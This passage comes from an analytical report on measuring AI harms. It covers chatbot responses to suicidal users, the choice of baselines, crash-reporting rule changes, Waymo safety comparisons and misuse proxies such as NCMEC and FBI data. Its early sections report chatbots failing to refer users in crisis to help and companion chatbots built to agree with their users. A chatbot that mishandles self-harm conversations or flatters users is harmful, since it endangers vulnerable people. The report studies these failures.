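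User growth also matters, because total harm rose only if relevant conversations grew by more than 80%. Mengesha and colleagues put the growth at 200%. But they also cite a survey by the digital-health firm Rock Health in which the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information only doubled, to 32%. If relevant conversations had also doubled, total harm would have risen by about 11%.

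The fall in the rate depends on the response tests, which are weaker evidence. OpenAI chose hard cases likely to draw bad responses and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Some journalists missed this warning. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time, but that figure appears to be the updated GPT-5's failure rate on the hard cases.

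Exaggerated failure rates would distort the trend only if the exaggeration differed between models. For example, if testers had picked cases because GPT-4o failed on them, almost any new model would look better. The assumed shares average 60% before August 2025 and about 12% afterwards, so the fall would vanish if the tests exaggerated GPT-4o's failures about five times as much as GPT-5's.

OpenAI's other figures support one step of the estimate and cast doubt on another. The company estimates that bad responses in real traffic have fallen by 65% since the August version of GPT-5, which is close to the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on hard cases found only 52% fewer bad responses, compared with an 87% drop in the estimate (from 60% to 8%). The clinicians' figure is also imprecise, since they agreed with one another in only 71–77% of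 cases.

Extending OpenAI's results to other companies is also risky, because ChatGPT's share of users had fallen to around 60% by the end of 2025. Some rivals may respond better. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that Anthropic's chatbot Claude offers crisis resources and "holds firm even when users push back". Others, such as companion chatbots designed to agree with their users, may respond worse.

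The table below shows how the result changes under different assumptions. The first row is the published result, and the others apply the paper's formulas to different inputs. The third row uses the clinicians' 52% from August onwards. The fourth assumes that other companies' chatbots, with 40% of use after July 2025, did not improve.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations in 2025 | Rate in 2025 | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
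|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.0 million | 0.33 | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |
| Uncertainty factor of 3 for harm | 4.0 million | 0.33 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Clinicians' comparison | 5.1 million | 0.43 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| No improvement at other companies | 5.3 million | 0.44 | 29% | 59% | 12% |
| Both of the previous two | 5.9 million | 0.50 | 17% | 74% | 9% |

None of these changes turns the fall into a rise. That would require chatbots to have responded worse on average after July 2025 than before, and no figure from OpenAI suggests they did. But a single plausible change would make "unclassifiable" the largest weight. The method also lowers the mitigating weight, however, by drawing the errors in harm and exposure independently. Both estimates contain the same user numbers, so errors in those numbers cancel out of the rate, and removing them would raise the published mitigating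 weight to about 68%. The rate probably fell, but nobody outside the companies can determine by how much.

Comparing whole years also hides when things changed, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike followed by a reversal. Their own assumptions, applied month by month, imply that harmful conversations rose to roughly 640,000 in July 2025 and then fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. The yearly totals show only that harm rose from 2024 to 2025.

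### Newer figures

OpenAI has since published nothing that would update the estimate. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives no new share of users. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in tests on challenging cases, but this is hard to use without a starting level. A rise from 40% to 60% safe responses would cut unsafe ones by a third, while a rise from 60% to 90% would cut them by three quarters.

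OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly half of those who see a reminder to take a break stop within five minutes. Time spent is a measure of exposure, but a poor one for self-harm, because even a short conversation can be dangerous.

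Even shares of users might not be comparable over time if the detection system changes. Suppose 0.10% of users are at risk and OpenAI's system finds them all, but also wrongly flags another 0.05%. The reported share is 0.15%. If an update to the system doubled the false alarms, the reported share would rise by a third, to 0.20%, even though the users hadn't changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that, for reasons like this, its later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

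Outsiders can measure some of this exposure themselves. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 12% of US teenagers had received emotional support from a chatbot. If Pew repeated the question every year, analysts would have a measure of exposure that counts people and does not depend on company data.

The best outside evidence on response quality is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made, and some protections had worsened. OpenAI replied that many of the tests may have ended before the parental controls took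 effect. That could explain some of the missing alerts to parents, but probably not the missing referrals, which ChatGPT should make in the conversation itself. The test covers only teenagers and doesn't cover 2024 or 2025. Still, repeating identical prompts measures a trend better than comparing company announcements about different tests.

### Whether rates or totals matter more

One argument for rates is that they compare products more fairly. A chatbot with ten times as many users as its rival will probably be involved in more harm even if it is safer, and a ranking by totals would steer people towards the more dangerous product. Engineers also need the rate to tell whether a new model handles a crisis better than the old one. Totals can also mislead because they leave out any harm that chatbots prevented, which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract.

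A small percentage of users can still be a very large number of people. ABC7 News notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 800 million weekly users shortly before the company published its 0.15% figure, which would amount to about 1.2 million people a week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* opened with the millions of people who send worrying messages each week, which is the scale crisis lines and hospitals have to plan for. A company also decides how fast to expand and whom to admit, so it bears some responsibility for growth in exposure.

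A company can also improve a rate without helping anyone. If the denominator is all conversations, a billion extra requests for recipes will lower the rate of harm. The narrower denominator that Mengesha and colleagues chose is harder to dilute, but it can still be diluted. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. An analyst who started counting implicit signs as well would add many milder conversations to the denominator. Chatbots probably handle these better, so the rate would fall.

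Total harm falls only if the rate falls faster than exposure grows. When exposure triples, the rate has to drop by more than two thirds, but in the self-harm estimate it dropped by 44%. Neither the total nor the rate can replace the other, so companies and researchers should publish both, along with the exposure figure and how they defined exposure.

They should also break the figures down by group. Santoro argues for separate medical denominators by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide unequal treatment. In the chatbot case the obvious group is teenagers, who feature in most of the highly publicised suicides. If teenagers had 5% of the relevant conversations, and their rate of harm rose from 0.60 to 0.80 while everyone else's fell to 0.31, the overall rate would still fall to 0.33.

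## Choosing the starting point and the comparison

A rate of harm is hard to interpret without a baseline. Comparing it with an earlier period shows whether harm is growing, and comparing it with a group such as human drivers shows whether an AI system does more harm than what it replaces. An analyst can choose either baseline to suit an argument, or choose a poor one by accident.

### American hives from different starting years

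The longest annual series on American bees comes from the USDA's honey report, which counts only colonies that produced honey. Choices' *The Evolution of Federal Programs for Beekeepers and Pollinator Data* traces it back to 1939. There were 4.4 million colonies in 1940, 5.9 million in 1947, 4.1 million in 1972 and 2.3 million in 2008. The number rose to 2.8 million in 2017 and was down to 2.4 million by 2025.

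The country has lost 59% of these colonies since 1947 and 41% since 1972, but it has gained 4% since 2008. Writers who want to show a recovery usually start around 2007, just after colony collapse disorder made the news. USAFacts' *How much have US bee populations fallen, and why?* reports growth of 10% from 2006 to 2022, when the count was 2.67 million. Starting in 2008 would have given 16%. By 2025 the count had returned to about its 2006 level.

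None of these years was normal. During the Second World War, Americans wanted honey because the government rationed sugar, and arms makers needed beeswax as a sealant, so federal departments encouraged people to keep bees. The 1947 peak came a year after inflation-adjusted honey prices reached their record. Using 1947 as the baseline therefore treats a wartime boom as normal for American beekeeping, and using 2008 treats a slump as normal.

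The end point needs as much care as the starting point. Comparing the 2.81 million colonies in the USDA NASS colony survey for January 2026 with the 2.3 million in the separate honey report for 2008 gives a rise of 22% that neither series shows.

Sometimes there is no earlier period to compare with, because nobody was measuring. Yearly surveys of winter honeybee colony losses began only after the alarm of 2006, and found losses of 31.8% and 36% in the first two years. These were compared with a "historically typical" loss of 15%, which came from industry experts' knowledge rather than a survey. A federal programme then adopted 15% as the normal yearly loss and compensated beekeepers for anything above it, until the government raised the figure to 22% in 2018. A beekeeper who lost 40% of their colonies every year had an excess loss of 25 percentage points before the change and 18 after it.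 Many kinds of AI harm also lack an earlier measured baseline, because people began to count them only once they were worried.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Agreeing on the period beforehand prevents cherry-picking, but luck can still affect the result. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether a growing population would make raw materials scarcer. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the dates, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, over ten years. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

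All five metals became cheaper in real terms. The $1,000 basket had lost 58% of its value, so Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Many people have since cited the result as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in other ten-year windows between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won in a little over 60% of them. Simon was lucky with the starting date, because 1980 followed a decade of high commodity prices.

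The re-analysis doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. Its windows overlap, so a single price surge can determine the winner in ten of them, and the whole period contains only about ten separate decades. If each decade were a coin toss, a given side would still win six or more of the ten 38% of the time. The bet was a poor test of whether the world was running out of metals.

### Showing every start and end

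The remedy is to calculate the change for every reasonable pair of start and end dates and publish all the results. The table shows these changes for eight years of data from the honey report, with a row for each starting year and a column for each end year.

| Start | 1947 | 1972 | 1985 | 1996 | 2008 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | +34% | −7% | −2% | −41% | −48% | −36% | −45% |
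| 1947 | | −31% | −27% | −56% | −61% | −53% | −59% |
| 1972 | | | +5% | −37% | −44% | −32% | −41% |
| 1985 | | | | −40% | −47% | −35% | −44% |
| 1996 | | | | | −12% | +8% | −8% |
| 2008 | | | | | | +22% | +4% |
| 2017 | | | | | | | −14% |

Of the 28 comparisons, 23 show a decline, but that doesn't make the long-term fall secure, because the USDA stopped including small beekeepers in the survey in 1986. All 16 comparisons that span that change show falls, of 32% to 61%. Of the 12 that don't, seven show a fall and five a rise.

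Some of the drop between 1985 and 1996 was probably real, because the government was withdrawing its price support for honey in those years. Nobody can tell from the series how much of the drop was real. It is safe to say that colony numbers fell by nearly a third between 1947 and 1972 and have gone up and down since 1996 without a clear trend.

These eight years are mostly peaks and troughs, which exaggerates the swings. A full version would use every year, fit a line through each window instead of comparing its two ends, and set a minimum length so that short windows don't dominate. The analyst also has to define a reasonable window before seeing the results, because a definition chosen afterward can be cherry-picked too.

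The count of AI incidents passes this test for direction. It has risen each year since 2022, so every window within that period shows an increase. Late reports and changes in how incidents are collected can still distort the count.

### When the counting rules change

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the requirements on June 16, 2025. Companies must now report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day deadline also applies when a self-driving car crashes and any vehicle has to be towed. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report, but only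 if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the self-driving car hit something. Earlier versions covered damage of any amount.

The order's definition of a crash did not change, so an analyst who checked only the definition would miss the break in the series, which could be large. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. If the new rules had removed all of those, the count would have fallen by more than three quarters with no change in safety. The real effect must be smaller, because companies still report minor crashes in which the self-driving car hit something.

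A second change lowered the number of records at the same time. The old rules often made several companies report the same crash, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. The 2025 order asks for only one report unless a second company knows something different.

NHTSA keeps the older files in a separate archive, which makes people less likely to join the two series by accident. The new order replaced the old one on the day it took effect, so there was no overlap period under both sets of rules that would have shown the size of the break. Analysts can still follow the kinds of crash that companies had to report under both versions, such as those in which an airbag went off.

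The trend may break again before long. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) leaves the order unchanged for now but announces a plan to make it a permanent regulation, which could change the thresholds again. The notice describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. A regulator with that aim has good reason to drop reports of minor dents, even though this makes earlier and later counts hard to compare.

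The AI Incident Database had a less visible break in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, write that it took in fewer reports that year because of limited data collection, not fewer incidents. The three were business students writing on the database's own blog, and they don't say how many reports it missed. If they are right, any growth rate that starts in 2022 is too high, because it includes the return to normal collection. 2022 is also a tempting starting year because ChatGPT came out that November.

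### Late reports and growing totals

Recent months in an incident database usually look quieter than they were, because some of their incidents have not been added yet. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps adding cases to past years. The Stanford AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023 in its 2024 edition and 149 for the same year in its 2025 edition, 21% more.

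Revising past counts changes the growth rate. The first published count for 2024 was 233, which is 56% above the revised 2023 count of 149 but 89% above the original count of 123. The second comparison is fairer because both counts were made equally soon after the year they cover. The 55% rise Stanford reports for 2025 is also based on counts of about the same age, because the 2026 edition kept the 2024 count of 233 published a year earlier.

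*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measured the time between an incident and a report of it. The delay averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports can raise an average but hardly affect a median. The paper's fitted curve for self-driving cars implies a median delay of about 17 days. A fake video is also public as soon as it spreads, whereas news of a crash may emerge only through an investigation or a lawsuit.

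Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting", which in its simplest form is one division:

**estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by this age**

The table applies the curve for self-driving cars to an imaginary type of incident that happens exactly 100 times every month.

| Time since the incidents | Share recorded | Recorded so far | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
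| 30 days | 59% | 59 | 1.71 |
| 90 days | 74% | 74 | 1.35 |
| 180 days | 82% | 82 | 1.22 |
| 365 days | 88% | 88 | 1.13 |

An uncorrected chart would show incidents falling by a third over the past year. The multipliers in the last column restore the flat line.

In practice the correction is less reliable, because it assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. If the database began recording 80% of incidents within 30 days, 80 records would mean about 100 incidents, but the old multiplier would give an estimate of 137. Faster recording would then look like a rise in incidents. Multiplying also leaves a month with no records at zero, and 57% of months in the self-driving series have no records.

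The paper's correction probably stops too early as well. It adjusts only the latest six months of data for self-driving cars and the latest four for deepfakes. According to its own fitted curve, 18% of self-driving incidents are still unreported after six months.

The choice of date can reverse a trend. Self-driving incidents declined from 2014 to early 2025 when counted by report date, but rose 44% every 37 months when counted by incident date. The report-date series may have counted articles instead of incidents, so the date might not be the only reason for the reversal. The incident date is the right one for a trend in harm, provided that recent months carry a correction or a warning.

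### Waymo against human drivers

An analyst needs a comparison group, not an earlier period, to show whether a self-driving car is safer than the person it replaces. The robotaxi company Waymo has published the most detailed comparison of this kind for any AI product. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

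Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can check them. It builds the human figure in four steps:

1. It takes police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. Comparing Waymo's cars with the number of crashes would make them look almost twice as dangerous as they are, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.
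3. It raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure is a national estimate and that reporting may differ between cities.

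Waymo's advantage over human drivers differs between cities mainly because the human benchmark differs. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles.

Teoh and colleagues instead compared unadjusted police records for human drivers with only those Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

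| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Waymo compared with humans | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

One method raises the human count to include minor crashes, and the other removes minor crashes from Waymo's count. Their agreement on the percentage is good evidence that neither adjustment created the result, although both depend on Waymo for the mileage. Mixing the columns would distort the result. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the second human rate gives an advantage of only 55%, while comparing its 0.28 with the first human rate gives 93%.

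Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than the human average, counting all crashes serious enough to report, including those without injuries. The human average gives most weight to the cities where people drive most, but weighting it by Waymo's mix of cities changes the result only to 67%.

### What critics dispute

Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare a machine with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also has data to answer the complaint that its cars are newer than most. In an insurance study that Waymo worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer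 injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as those involving occupied ones, the 81% advantage would shrink to about 74%. Waymo's best reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its cars have 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys than human drivers do.

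The 2025 reporting rules may leave out some minor injury crashes. Waymo says companies must report every crash with an alleged injury. But under the order's wording, a company might not have to report a light bump to a stationary self-driving car if a passenger complained of neck pain and did not go to hospital. Such a gap would matter because almost half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another. Even if the rules had left half of those crashes unreported, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than humans. The airbag figure is not affected, because the order has always covered airbag crashes.

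The comparison leaves out some harms. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. A car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything, and a crash rate doesn't include such delays. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, and the company considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths. At the human rate in the institute's data, 271 million miles would result in roughly six involvements in fatal crashes, so one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably.

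Waymo's answer to the worry that robotaxis will add traffic is weaker. It says total miles driven would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but that threshold is wrong because the effect depends on what each ride replaces. A robotaxi ride that replaces driving could cover more than five times the distance before it cancelled out the safety benefit, while one that replaces a train trip adds some risk of a crash with every mile.

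The comparison with humans also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are getting safer, because the published rates average all the miles since the service began. A recent deterioration would barely show. To see the trend, an analyst has to subtract an older total from the current one. Waymo's website still uses an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles as an example. The present figures imply about 80 in 271.3 million. The rate was therefore 0.48 per million miles in the earlier period and about 0.23 since then. Some of that fall could come from new cities or from changes in how Waymo selects crashes, but it suggests that the cars were improving or at least not getting worse.

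The human crash rate used for comparison also changes. In Phoenix, human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes rose from 4.42 per million miles in 2021 to 5.55 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. A robotaxi with a constant rate of 1.1 would have had 75% fewer crashes per mile than humans in 2021 and 80% fewer in 2024, with no improvement in its driving.

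## Indirect measures of misuse

Misuse is harder to track than accidents. A robotaxi company knows when one of its cars has crashed and must report the crash to a regulator. But a criminal who clones a voice to trick someone out of their savings doesn't report it, and the victim may never find out that the voice was fake.

Failed attempts are even harder to see than successful ones. Mengesha and colleagues point out that their method assumes risk builds up through recorded use, but attackers declare nothing and failed attacks go unreported. A hundred successful frauds could come from a thousand attempts or a million, and an analyst who can't tell which can't calculate a success rate. Offenders banned by one company can also switch to a rival's product or run a freely available model on their own computer, where nobody sees what they ask for. The first company's figures would then fall even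 though the offenders were as active as before.

Analysts therefore fall back on proxies, most of which come from organisations that look for offenders or hear from victims. These counts rise and fall with *detection effort*, meaning how hard someone looks for a harm, because a harm is more likely to be recorded when someone looks harder for it.

### Reports of AI-made child abuse imagery

US companies that learn of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

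Amazon says it scanned billions of files from the public web to remove abuse material before training its AI models. The software flagged 1,098,047 files, and Amazon reported them all. These reports did not mean that Amazon had found 1.1 million AI-made images. Human reviewers later found that 99.60% of the flagged files were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew those reports, which left 4,376 confirmed cases.

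Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's reporting form has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for a new AI-made abuse image, a typed request for one, an old abuse photograph that a user uploads to an AI tool, or an old one in training data. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-made abuse material, and the press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. Six months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-made material, which means that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports did not.

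NCMEC had little chance of noticing the error from the reports alone. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told The Star that Amazon was "really an outlier" and had supplied almost no information (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). But NCMEC designed the form, and Pfefferkorn notes that NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways.

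NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 reports:

| What the report describes | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate it | 30,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
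| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |

Without Amazon, these categories add up to about 330,000. A later version of the web page, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, puts the 2025 total at "more than 400,000", the number left after subtracting Amazon's withdrawn reports from 1.5 million. The missing 70,000 probably belong in the last row, because EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports.

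NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse imagery. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table. A strict count would include only the 7,000, because someone who uploads an old abuse photograph to an AI tool commits a crime without necessarily making a new image. The broader count is 26 times the strict one, and neither has a trend yet because the breakdown covers only one year.

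The total rose from 2024 to 2025, but the size of the rise is uncertain. It is 22-fold if all 1.5 million reports are counted, and sixfold if Amazon's withdrawn reports are left out. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those carried the AI label, everyone else filed about 36,000 that year, and the rise outside Amazon was elevenfold.

The checkbox also misses a lot of AI-made material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while companies ticked the box for just over 11,000 of the files they submitted. A yearly count of the staff's labels would be a better indicator than the number of ticked boxes, although it would still depend on which files companies send and how many the staff can examine.

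Changes in the law can move these figures more than changes in crime do. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new figure more realistic. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports for EU countries fell by about 58% when a rule that took effect in December 2020 barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. The abuse itself had not fallen by that much. The EU's temporary exemption from that rule expired on April 3, 2026, so the total for 2026 may also drop. Amazon's improved filter will probably lower it too.

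The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts AI-made abuse images it has identified itself. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve, and the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025. This count doesn't have the checkbox problem, but it can rise if analysts search more websites, and one offender with an image generator can add hundreds of images to it. Both organisations' figures rise even without Amazon's false alarms, so AI-made abuse imagery is very probably increasing, though it is unclear how fast.

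### Fraud complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from people who know they have lost money, so its figures depend less on companies' scanning. Mengesha and colleagues report that complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of the investment complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million.

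Victims mention AI in a complaint only if they suspect it was used. More convincing fakes could therefore lower the count, while news stories about deepfakes could raise it. A broader count would include the roughly 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-made media. Depending on which count is used, AI might have played a part in anywhere from 6% to 85% of investment fraud complaints.

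The number of complaints also depends on how many victims come forward. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of US consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3% between 2024 and 2025, complaints would have grown by half even if the number of victims had stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues use the 4.8% figure to suggest that the cryptocurrency scams could have had 1.24 million victims in 2025. That is probably too high, because the average loss per investment complaint was almost $120,000, and people who lose that much are more likely to complain than people who lose $50 on a fake product.

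Mengesha and colleagues left deepfake investment scams unclassified because calculating a rate also requires the number of people scammers approached. They think harm and exposure both rose, but could not tell which rose faster. Security firms report steep increases, such as a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024, but these figures include other crimes and depend on what the firms' products catch. The AI Incident Database did not settle the question either. Its matching entries rose from 13 to 21, but the researchers' language model estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims in the 2025 entries.

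They also guess that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting the scams. The guess is reasonable, but a newspaper could easily report it as a finding.

### Account bans, threat reports and cyberattacks

AI companies see misuse that never reaches the police. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, and Trout and colleagues use that number as one of their measures of incidents. The ban series has no data for 2023, and they had to estimate part of 2024 by extending a straight line backwards.

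A company controls almost everything about its ban count. It writes the rules, builds the detector and decides how much suspicion justifies a ban. A single fraud ring that opens a thousand accounts can make the count jump. The count can also rise because the company starts banning people before they have done any harm.

Threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have uncovered, contain much more detail. In November 2025 Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding tool to attack banks, technology companies and government agencies with little human involvement. One case proves that this kind of attack is possible, but the number of published cases is a poor trend indicator because companies choose which ones to investigate and publish.

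Even aggregate figures cover only the offenders a company caught. Mengesha and colleagues cite Anthropic data on 793 offenders the company identified between March 2025 and February 2026. The median offender in this group had sought AI help with about 15 attack techniques. Someone who asks about a single technique is probably harder to spot, so the median for all offenders, including those not caught, may well be lower.

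For cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues used breach data that the telecoms company Verizon collects from police, insurers and security firms. Between the year ending in October 2024 and the year ending in October 2025, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. An analyst could report either trend, but neither is reliable. Verizon did not know the size of the firm in about 70% of the breaches. Among firms of known size, the share of breaches at large ones fell from 42% to 12%. That drop looks more like a change in who supplied data than in whom criminals attacked.

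Failed attacks are missing from the data as well. At large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were successful breaches. Banks surely repel more attacks than these figures suggest, but they have little reason to disclose them. The data also do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use AI. That is plausible, but it means that a count of AI-enabled attacks would be little different from a count of all sophisticated attacks, and could not show what AI had added. With no reliable trend in harm or exposure, the researchers declined to classify the case.

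### Removals and prevalence samples

Platforms also count the posts, images and links they remove, but these counts can have little to do with harm. Trout and colleagues found that more than 80% of the actions OpenAI reported taking on its own initiative in 2024 came from one bulk deletion, made when it withdrew a feature that let people find other users' shared conversations. Trout and colleagues left out the deletion, which would have made the 2024 figure at least five times as large and could have hidden a real increase in 2025.

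A *prevalence sample* avoids much of this problem. The platform picks views of its content at random, has people check them, and estimates what share of all views were of harmful material. Meta and YouTube have published such estimates for years. Suppose a platform removes 200,000 harmful posts in one year and 500,000 the next, because a new detector finds them before many people have seen them. If harmful posts fell from 0.10% of views to 0.05% over the same period, someone looking only at removals would conclude that the problem was getting worse, even though the harmful share of views had halved.

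The company figures in Trout and colleagues' index are all counts of detections or actions, not prevalence samples. The nearest equivalent from an AI company is OpenAI's October 2025 figure that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning. Like a prevalence figure, it doesn't rise just because ChatGPT gains users, but it concerns people in distress, not offenders. A comparable figure for misuse would require people to check randomly chosen conversations, including ones that no detector had flagged.

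Random checks have weaknesses too. The platform still decides what counts as harmful, and reviewers may fail to recognise a good deepfake. Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. The checks may have to exclude private messages, where much fraud and extortion takes place. Counting views gives little weight to some serious harms. A fake nude that 20 classmates see can devastate the girl it depicts, but it would almost never turn up in a random sample of a platform's billions of views.

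### Did deepfake risk jump in March 2022?

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to solve the denominator problem for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. It uses 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, described in 1,114 reports between March 2017 and September 2025.

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from GitHub, a code-sharing website where users can star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. They then built a model that predicts the monthly number of incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. Their measure of risk is the gap between the actual and predicted numbers, on a logarithmic scale. An algorithm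 divided this measure into periods with different averages and placed the start of a lasting rise in March 2022.

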